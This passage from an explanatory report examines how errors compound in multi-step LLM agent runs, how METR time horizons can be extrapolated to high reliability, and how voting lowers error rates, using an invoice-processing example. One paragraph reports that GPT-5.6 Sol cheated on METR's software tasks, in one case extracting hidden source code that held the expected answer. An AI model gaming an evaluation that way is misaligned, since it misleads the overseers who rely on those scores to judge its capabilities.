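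The running-sum experiments resemble the first comparison. Steps that the models performed almost perfectly in isolation became harder inside a run, so the models completed fewer runs without an error than the isolated rates implied. Self-conditioning worsened only the runs that already contained an error.

*APIFlow-Bench* also multiplied the success rates of subtasks run in isolation, but its agents succeeded more often than the product of those rates. Self-conditioning can't explain that. Either the grader passed runs that contained errors, or completing earlier subtasks made later ones easier. Both are plausible because agents working with business services can take shortcuts and reuse what they have learned. The running-sum task allowed neither, since every number affected the total and no turn made the next one easier.

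The two studies' findings about how errors behave are therefore compatible. Together they show that the product of isolated success rates can be too low or too high, depending on the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a counterexample, which shows that a run's chance of success doesn't follow from correct probabilities for each of its steps. It also reports that errors at different steps were linked in recorded runs of up to 50 steps by four models.

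Chen and colleagues recommend independence only as a null model. They think the evidence suggests that runs either go well or go badly wrong. They cite Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly related to how full the model's context was. Self-conditioning would produce this kind of pattern, though Chen and colleagues say researchers can't yet reliably predict what sets off a breakdown.

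### Differences between invoices and changes during a run

Errors can also look dependent when the test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of the company's invoices are clear PDFs, on which the agent errs at 0.1% of steps, and half are poor scans, on which it errs at 10%. Within each group, errors are independent. The average error rate is 5.05%, and if errors were independent at that rate, 35% of invoices would go through all 20 steps without an error. But 98% of the PDFs and 12% of the scans do, which makes 55% overall.

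Statisticians call the chance of an error at the next step, given none so far, the *hazard*. In this example it falls from 5.05% at the first step to 1.3% at the twentieth. It falls even though the agent gets no better at any invoice, because most of the scans have already had an error and the runs still without one are mostly PDFs. The company can avoid this illusion by calculating the product separately for PDFs and scans, as Postman did for each model and world.

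Some steps can also be riskier than others. Wang and colleagues located the first fault in each of their 95 failed runs and found that it typically occurred 18% of the way through. If every step carried the same small risk, the first fault would typically occur about halfway through. A constant risk would produce such early faults only if it were high enough to cause a fault in almost every run. The early steps, in which agents chose a plan and gathered facts, were therefore probably riskier than the later ones. The symptom typically appeared after another 67% of the run, so a company that recorded only when a problem became visible would blame the wrong steps.

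The opposite can happen when late steps are harder than early ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 400 consecutive records with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, keep a count, and recognise whether the code had appeared before, much as an invoice agent checks for an earlier payment. Over 20 runs, the hazard for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

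Part of this rise came from the design of the test. Duplicates 300 records apart can occur only late in a run, and the model often missed them. When the gap was 5 or 40 records, it missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so it had not become worse at catching these. But it also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. The test can't show whether this increase came from the length of the record, the number of codes or the passage of time.

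The same experiment shows how a single error can look like many. The model never lost count in 8,000 steps, but when Serval changed one of its counts by ten, the model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Each later line was wrong, even though the model had correctly added one every time. If the company scored an invoice run by its totals alone, one misread amount could count as an error at every later step that used it. The errors would then look strongly dependent, although the agent had made only one.

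### How a company can test its own process

The invoice company could run the test in six stages:

1. Decide what counts as an error at each step and what counts as a failed run before seeing any results. Judge each step by what the agent did with the input it received, so that an error it merely carried forward doesn't count again.
2. Test each step in isolation on 500 invoices with correct inputs, and record whether each invoice is a clear PDF, a scan, a foreign invoice and so on.
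3. Run the whole process on another 500 invoices from the same mix, and have someone grade every step as well as the outcome.
4. For each type of invoice, compare the product of the isolated success rates with the share of error-free runs. Count successful runs separately, because some of them will contain errors that a later step corrected.
5. Calculate the error rate at each step among runs with no earlier error, and again among runs with one.
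6. Restart some invoices halfway through, once with a correct record of the earlier steps and once with an error planted in it.

The sixth stage is necessary because a high error rate after an earlier error could mean either that the first error misled the agent or that the invoice is hard to read. Restarting the same invoice with and without the planted error keeps the difficulty the same.

If the agent errs more often after a clean history than in isolation, the company can shorten the record it gives the agent, or give each step to a fresh agent with only the information it needs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used separate agents for the moves of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, and the error rate per move stayed stable as the puzzle grew longer. But a fresh agent still depends on its inputs. *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (2025) points out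 that systems that divide work this way often assume each subtask's output is reliable, and that this assumption frequently fails in practice.

Five hundred invoices are enough only if errors are fairly common. At an error rate of 1% per step, a gap of less than about five percentage points between the product and the observed share could be chance, and the uncertainty is larger if invoices cluster by supplier. A pattern found on harder invoices or with a weaker model might not hold for the rare errors that remain at the target rate. If the company doesn't want to rely on that pattern, it can use Boole's inequality instead, adding up the error rates it measures inside real runs.

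## Extrapolating from 50% success to 99% and beyond

The invoice company could avoid months of testing if published measurements already showed how reliable its agent is. The best-known measurement is METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But the company needs 9,999 successes in 10,000 runs, so it would have to extrapolate from 50% success to 99.99%, and researchers disagree about which curve to use. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is 14 minutes on one curve and less than a minute on others.

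### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the method. The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and sets each task's human time to the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that 29% of the tasks have no valid measurement of this kind, so METR uses an expert's value for them instead.

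The agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, and the 80% horizon is the value of t at which the chance is 80%.

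METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, cautions that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works, and that 1,000 separate one-hour problems do not make a 1,000-hour task. The company's 1,000 invoices a day are likewise 1,000 short tasks. If a clerk needs 15 minutes for each, the company wants to know whether the agent's 99.99% horizon for invoices is at least 15 minutes.

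### The latest figures

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, second-hand from The Information, that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

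Earlier figures from 2026 are highly uncertain. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. It quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

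For GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts to cheat. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR considers none of these estimates reliable.

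Models' 80% horizons are much shorter than their 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a single-author preprint, refits METR's public data and gets a 50% horizon of about 11 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The slope of that fit implies an 80% horizon of about 68 minutes, roughly a tenth as long.

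### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

If invoices were as hard as tasks at the agent's 50% horizon, 500 of the company's 1,000 daily payments would fail. There would be 200 failures a day at the 80% horizon and ten at the 99% horizon, which is still 100 times the company's limit.

METR explains that an accurate 99% horizon would require many more tasks. These tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The estimate would also be more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. If the grader wrongly rejected every solution to three of the 228 tasks, a perfect agent would score 98.7%. Undetected cheating would make scores too high.

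METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. But two horizons can double at the same rate while one stays a thousand times shorter than the other. The company needs to know the size of that gap, which depends on the shape of the curve.

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that the hazard, here the chance of failing in the next minute of human time, is constant. The chance of success is then

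2^(−t/h)

and h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is p^n with minutes in place of steps. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task, which would mean that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

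Ord found that this curve fitted the results of six agents about as well as METR's, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which he considered within the margin of error. The curve also predicts that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and that each further nine of reliability shortens the horizon tenfold.

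With the seven-month doubling time that METR had reported, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag would be 22 months for the 99% horizon and almost four years for the 99.99% horizon. These lags assume that the hazard keeps falling at the same pace for tasks of every length. The version of Ord's essay *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) on the website of the research organisation Forethought points out that horizons at every success rate can grow by the same factor only if the hazard shrinks by that factor throughout.

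People's success rates did not fit the constant-hazard curve. In METR's data, people succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the data might mix people of different ability. He noted that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same effect for agents.

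### Declining hazards

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on:

2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The parameter κ sets the curve's shape. The hazard is constant when κ = 1, falls during the task when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1. Zhao summarises Hamilton's estimates of κ as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

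In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result in February 2026 and gave up his earlier hypothesis. He was convinced because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. The shape parameter had also stayed near 0.6 as models improved, so their progress came from a lower hazard throughout the task.

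If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the more steeply falling hazard does better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones, because more of its failures come early. For a given 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is therefore shorter with a falling hazard than with a constant one.

### The 99% horizon of a 16-hour agent

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or 960 minutes. Under a constant hazard, its 99% horizon is

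960 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 960 × 0.0145 = 13.9 minutes

For a Weibull curve, the factor 0.0145 is raised to the power 1/κ. With κ = 0.6 it becomes 0.00086, which gives a 99% horizon of 50 seconds. On METR's log-logistic curve, the 99% horizon is h × 99^(−1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. Among the leading models on the current suite, Zhao's estimates of 1/β range from 0.993 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.649 for Claude Opus 4.6. The table applies these estimates to the same 16-hour horizon.

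| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 4.5 hours | 8.7 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Log-logistic, Gemini 3 Pro's slope | 4.0 hours | 10 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Log-logistic, Claude Opus 4.6's slope | 1.6 hours | 29 seconds | 0.015 seconds |

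The longest estimate is about 3 times the shortest at 80% success, almost 30 times at 99% and more than 500 times at 99.99%. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, every estimate would be 2.5 times as long, so these ratios would stay the same.

Part of this spread comes from the different slopes, but the choice of curve matters even for a single set of results. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic curve. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve as more plausible before looking at the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

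The Weibull curve for people is badly wrong for short tasks. With a shape of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, it puts their 99% horizon at about 0.06 seconds, yet people do many longer things correctly more than 99% of the time. A curve that describes tasks of minutes and hours reasonably well can therefore be useless for predicting success on tasks that take seconds.

### Easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard

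Zhao accepts that success declines with task length as the curves describe, but disputes that this shows a falling hazard within each task. Long and short tasks in METR's suite are different tasks, and some are harder per minute than others. The mix of clear PDFs and poor scans in the previous section had the same effect within a run, where the hazard fell only because most of the surviving runs were easy ones.

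Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Each task has a constant hazard.

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | A single constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93.3% | 50.0% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| 2 hours | 87.1% | 25.0% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| 4 hours | 75.8% | 6.3% | 41.0% | 26.4% |
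| 8 hours | 57.4% | 0.4% | 28.9% | 6.9% |

The last column shows the success rates we would see if every task had the same constant hazard and one-hour tasks succeeded 71.7% of the time. The average success rate falls much more slowly. An analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, though this is not true of any task in the example.

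Zhao proves that this ambiguity is general. Every log-logistic curve with β of at most 1, and every Weibull curve with shape κ of at most 1, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from a suitable mixture of tasks with rising hazards. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty between tasks. The fitted κ was 0.532, close to the 0.6 that persuaded Ord. Under Zhao's model, a fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that κ within a task is at least 0.6.

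If the hazard really falls within each run, the company should concentrate its checks on the early steps. If invoices differ in difficulty, it should separate out the hard ones. In the example above, the 99% horizon is 1.6 minutes for the mixture but 8.7 minutes for the easy tasks alone. If the hazard rises, the company should keep runs short.

### What repeated runs reveal

Repeated attempts at the same task show how far an agent's successes cluster on particular tasks, which the curve does not. In METR's data, successes cluster strongly. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

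Zhao uses this agreement to estimate whether the hazard rises or falls. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally difficult task twice as long. In the example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed on 87.1% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 56.0% on average, which is the same as the success rate of a single attempt at a two-hour task.

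If the hazard rises within a task, a single task needs less than twice the length to be as risky as two attempts. If the hazard falls, it needs more. For a within-task Weibull shape k,

chance that both attempts succeed at length t = chance that one attempt succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

With k = 2, the equivalent task is 1.41 times as long, and with k = 0.5 it is four times as long.

Zhao applied this method to METR's two public data releases, which contain 41,629 runs of 170 tasks and 24,008 runs of 228 tasks. The releases share some tasks and runs, so they are not independent tests. For the ten leading models in the newer release, the equivalent task was between 1.3 and 1.7 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. The 95% interval lay entirely below a doubling for nine of these ten models and for all five leading models in the older release. In the main analyses, no model's interval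 lay entirely above a doubling, so Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard.

The result for the newer release depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, no leading model's interval lay entirely below a doubling. Random errors in the human times would tend to hide a rising hazard, but Zhao could not determine what caused the difference.

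Attempts can also agree for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If METR launches several attempts together and a server fails, they all fail, and the extra agreement looks like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of attempts from batches that started at least an hour apart. All five leading models in the older release still had intervals below a doubling, but only three of the five that could be tested in the newer release did. This check does not remove agreement caused by a fault that persists across batches.

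The method also assumes that the distribution of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, that METR did not rerun tasks because of their results, and that METR's log-logistic curve describes average success correctly. Zhao could not verify these assumptions from the data and did not correct for the large number of intervals. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results.

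### Does a long task behave like a short one continued?

Even if all these conditions hold, any conclusion about what happens during a task also requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task of the same kind that continues for another hour. This assumption cannot be tested with METR's data, because no task appears at two lengths.

The assumption may well be wrong. An ordinary invoice might take a clerk 15 minutes, while a disputed one takes two hours because the contract is ambiguous. Resolving the dispute is a different kind of work from processing eight ordinary invoices. If difficulty grows faster than human time, long tasks fail more often even when an agent's hazard stays the same throughout each task. Zhao's results would then reflect differences between tasks rather than agents getting worse as they work.

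Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on versions of the same task cut off at several points, and planting errors to separate the effects of difficulty, earlier mistakes and recovery. Some of this has already been done for a very simple task in the running-sum experiments.

### Other analyses of the same data

Nguyen and Fithian question whether human time measures difficulty evenly. They fitted a flexible curve to the relation between the two instead of a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did, especially for models with horizons of 2 to 15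 minutes. For the strongest models, the different curves were nearly the same.

The flat stretch matters for high reliability because most of the 16-hour agent's 99% horizons in the table fall within or below it. If an agent succeeds on 97% of 30-minute tasks, giving it 5-minute tasks may hardly raise its success rate. The company might divide a 15-minute invoice into three parts and find that each part fails almost as often as the whole.

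According to Zhao's summary, Jonas Moss found that the 80% horizon is also sensitive to modeling assumptions. He allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and distinguished an agent's chance of success on a typical task from its average over all tasks of that length. This changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. A company that has to pay every invoice it receives needs the average, because unusually hard invoices cause many of the failures.

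Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría of how often agents succeed four times in a row. The task length at which they did so half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would be four times shorter. The gap is smaller because successes cluster on the same tasks. But an agent that succeeds four times in a row half the time has a success rate per attempt of at most 84%, so this measure is still far from 99%.

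### What the data can say about 99.99%

To complete a 15-minute task 99.99% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 1,730 hours, or 43 working weeks, under a constant hazard. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, it would need about 630,000 hours, or 315 working years. If the horizon is now one work week and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach the first figure in less than two years and the second in just over four. But METR's data do not show which curve, if either, holds at 99.99% reliability.

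All of these curves also assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. If one run in 1,000 fails for a reason unrelated to the task's length, such as a lost connection or a habit of ignoring one instruction, the agent has no 99.99% horizon. METR evaluates a model on about 1,000 runs, and even if all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000.

METR's tasks also differ from the company's work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents and very few tasks that punish mistakes. His conclusion that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace many workers goes too far, since Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well across METR's software tasks as a whole. But they also cite Mertens and colleagues,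 who found that it predicts success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon measured on software may therefore be a poor guide to how well AI handles invoices, where a single wrong transfer can be irreversible.

The published horizons are more useful for choosing which agents to test. In all the curves in the table, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon above an hour and a half, so it should usually complete 15-minute software tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 minutes would not be worth a long trial. Since the invoices all take roughly the same time, the company can measure the failure rate at that length directly with the 30,000-invoice test and does not need a curve across task lengths.

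## Lowering the error rate by repetition and voting

Suppose the tests show that the invoice company's agent gets each of the 20 steps wrong once in 1,000 times. About 20 of the 1,000 invoices a day would then contain an error, but the company tolerates only one failure in ten days. To meet that limit, the agent would have to make errors 200 times less often. The company could have several copies of the agent do each step and use the majority answer, instead of waiting for a better model.

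Engineers have known since the 1950s that unreliable parts can make a reliable machine. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1956) considered circuits of simple logic gates that each sometimes give a wrong output. He found that enough redundancy can bring the chance of a wrong result towards zero (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018, *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics*).

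Repetition and voting lower the error rate only if the parts are good enough to begin with and don't fail together. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) extends the idea to whole computers and, in one of its two models, explicitly assumes that a component's malfunctions are independent from one use to the next. Copies of a language model often make few enough errors for voting to help, but it is much less certain that their errors are independent.

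### Two votes out of three

Let q be the probability that one copy gets a step wrong, and suppose that three copies err independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are. The probability is

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

For q = 1 in 1,000, this comes to 3 errors per million, which is within the company's limit of 5 per million for each step. Voting helps less when the copies err more often. An error rate of 10% falls only to 2.8%, a rate of 50% stays the same, and a rate of 60% rises to 64.8%.

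The formula treats any two wrong copies as if they gave the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, there is no majority and the company can ask for more votes. The formula therefore slightly overstates the error rate for a step such as reading a bank account number, which a model can get wrong in many ways.

The error rate also depends on how often the copies vote. If three copies each processed a whole invoice and then voted on the result, each would be wrong on about 2% of invoices, and the vote could be wrong on 1,160 per million. Voting after every step reduces this to 60 per million, because a copy's mistake at one step no longer affects its votes at the others. The copies have to vote on an action before the software carries it out, because if each copy released the money, the supplier would be paid three times.

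Splitting the voters into groups raises the error rate. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine copies that vote together with three groups of three whose majorities then vote. If each copy errs independently 10% of the time, its formulas give an error rate of 0.09% for the single vote and 0.23% for the groups. The groups do worse because four wrong copies, a minority of the nine, can decide the outcome if two of them are in each of two groups.

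### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues presented MAKER, a system that uses voting with language models, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

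MAKER works as follows:

1. Each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. The model answers with the next move and the new positions.
2. The software collects answers to the same prompt until one answer has k more votes than any other. It passes the winning positions to the next call.
3. The software discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks for another.

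Let p be the probability that a single answer is right. In the worst case all the wrong answers agree, so that the vote is a race between two candidates. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The mirror image replaces k right votes with wrong ones, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. This factor is the same for every sequence, so the right answer wins with probability

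1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

| Required lead k | Wrong decisions if p = 99.9% | Chance of a million-move solution without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote allows a run about 1,000 times as long, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With p = 90%, each additional vote allows a run only nine times as long, and the 20-disk puzzle would need a lead of eight votes for a 95% chance of success.

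For the invoice company, requiring a lead of two votes would leave 1 error per million at each step, compared with 3 per million for a majority of three. Both methods usually stop after two matching votes. When the first two votes differ, MAKER's rule keeps collecting votes until one answer leads by two, whereas the third vote decides under the majority rule. Two thirds of the majority rule's errors arise this way.

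Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Its error rate was comparable to those of more advanced models, and it was much cheaper. They accepted an answer once it led by three votes, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It would also have done so under a simpler rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes.

Small steps were essential. If a single call produced 1,000 moves, each with an error rate of 0.1%, only 37% of the answers would be entirely right. With 10,000 moves per call, only about 1 answer in 22,000 would be entirely right. The right answer might still be the most common one, but the number of calls needed to collect enough copies of it grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

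### Were MAKER's errors independent?

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. No move went wrong both times, which they took as a sign that errors were sufficiently independent. But at an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, each test contained only about ten errors. Even if one error in four had recurred in the second test, the chance of seeing no overlap would still have been about 5%. The result rules out a high rate of repeated errors, but not the lower rate that would matter to the invoice company.

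The full run provided a larger sample of a million moves. If every move had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of them. Both were wrong much more often, especially when the software accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the overall error rate only slightly but removed many of the cases where both votes were wrong.

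One move needed 18 votes. The model sometimes treated the bottom disk of a stack as the top one and wrongly placed disk 13 there. Two different answers with this mistake received votes. They contained the same illegal move but listed the disks in different orders after it, so the software counted their votes separately. If it had compared only the moves, it would have combined those votes, and the wrong answer would have come closer to winning.

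The copies erred on the same moves because some moves were harder than others. They did not influence each other, since the software sent each prompt separately. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern in their estimation questions. Once they subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors of its copies were almost uncorrelated.

An average error rate can therefore hide the steps on which voting is likely to fail. If p is 60% at one step, MAKER's rule with a lead of three gets that step wrong 23% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long run.

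### From a puzzle to real work

The Towers of Hanoi suited this method unusually well. The prompt gave the model all the information it needed, including a strategy that determined every move. Two correct answers were always identical, which made votes easy to count. Meyerson and colleagues concede that an ordinary program could have solved the puzzle, but their aim was to test long runs rather than to find a solution.

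Some of the invoice steps, such as copying an amount from a clear PDF, resemble these moves because they have one right answer that software can compare exactly. But when someone chooses a ledger account for an unusual purchase, two accounts may both be defensible, and the company's rules may not specify which one to use.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general version, in which the model itself divided a task and voted on the divisions. It solved every five-digit multiplication in their test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. They call these experiments preliminary, and the answers were again exact numbers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites MAKER as an example of the division and cross-checking that its theory recommends, but calls the match only structural because the theory assumes a different kind of check.

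Voting does help on a wider range of tasks when errors are common. *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) reports on a method in which several copies of a model propose answers and the system selects among them. It raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 58.8% to 71.3%. The copies also exchanged internal data, so this was more than a simple vote, and the 28.7% error rate is still thousands of times higher than the invoice company's limit.

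### When the wrong answer is the most likely one

How much voting helps depends on how the errors are spread across invoices. In each row of this table, a single copy makes 1,000 errors per million invoices at one step, and the copies err independently on any given invoice.

| Where the errors occur | Errors per million with 3 votes | With 11 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Every invoice has a 0.1% error rate | 3 | practically 0 |
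| 1 invoice in 100 has a 10% error rate | 280 | 3 |
| 1 invoice in 800 has an 80% error rate | 1,120 | 1,235 |
| 1 invoice in 1,000 always goes wrong | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Voting removes errors on invoices that the agent usually gets right, but on those it usually gets wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. If the American supplier's invoice is dated 03/04, meaning March 4, and the agent reads this as April 3 four times out of five, a larger vote will settle on April 3.

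*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In the third row of the table, this limit is 1 in 800, or 1,250 per million. In the second row it is zero, because even the difficult invoices have an error rate below one half. Correlated errors therefore don't always limit how far voting can lower the error rate, although the company needs more votes when errors are correlated.

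Running the same model repeatedly helps little when its answers hardly vary. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to stand in for individual human voters. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and Llama for 84–90%. For the group the models represented worst, five runs were no more accurate than one, within statistical error.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

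Models from different developers might have different weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. It compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another.

| Leaderboard | Observed agreement | Agreement if wrong choices were random |
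|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed more often. But on the Hugging Face questions, each factor raised agreement by only about seven percentage points when the researchers allowed for the other factors. More accurate models agreed more, even when their designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

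These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Tempting wrong options increase the agreement, and they would also lead a vote to the wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key increase it too, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as making the same error. For this reason, the percentages are probably somewhat too high.

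On the 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and the average accuracy of 74.6%, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A user who doesn't know which model is best would gain from the vote, so the paper's conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong.

The gain is still much smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent. In that case, fifteen models with these accuracies would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting can't identify which model is right. Some shared errors came from the questions themselves. Several of the hardest questions were about a document that none of the models had received, much as every copy of the invoice agent would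 lack a page that the scanner had missed.

Forecasting offers a third kind of evidence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single source with some noise. But he measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two good forecasters give an unlikely event a 10% chance and it happens, both have a large error without having made a mistake. The correlation therefore exaggerates how much the models share mistakes in reasoning. The models are also several generations old.

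### How many votes are correlated votes worth?

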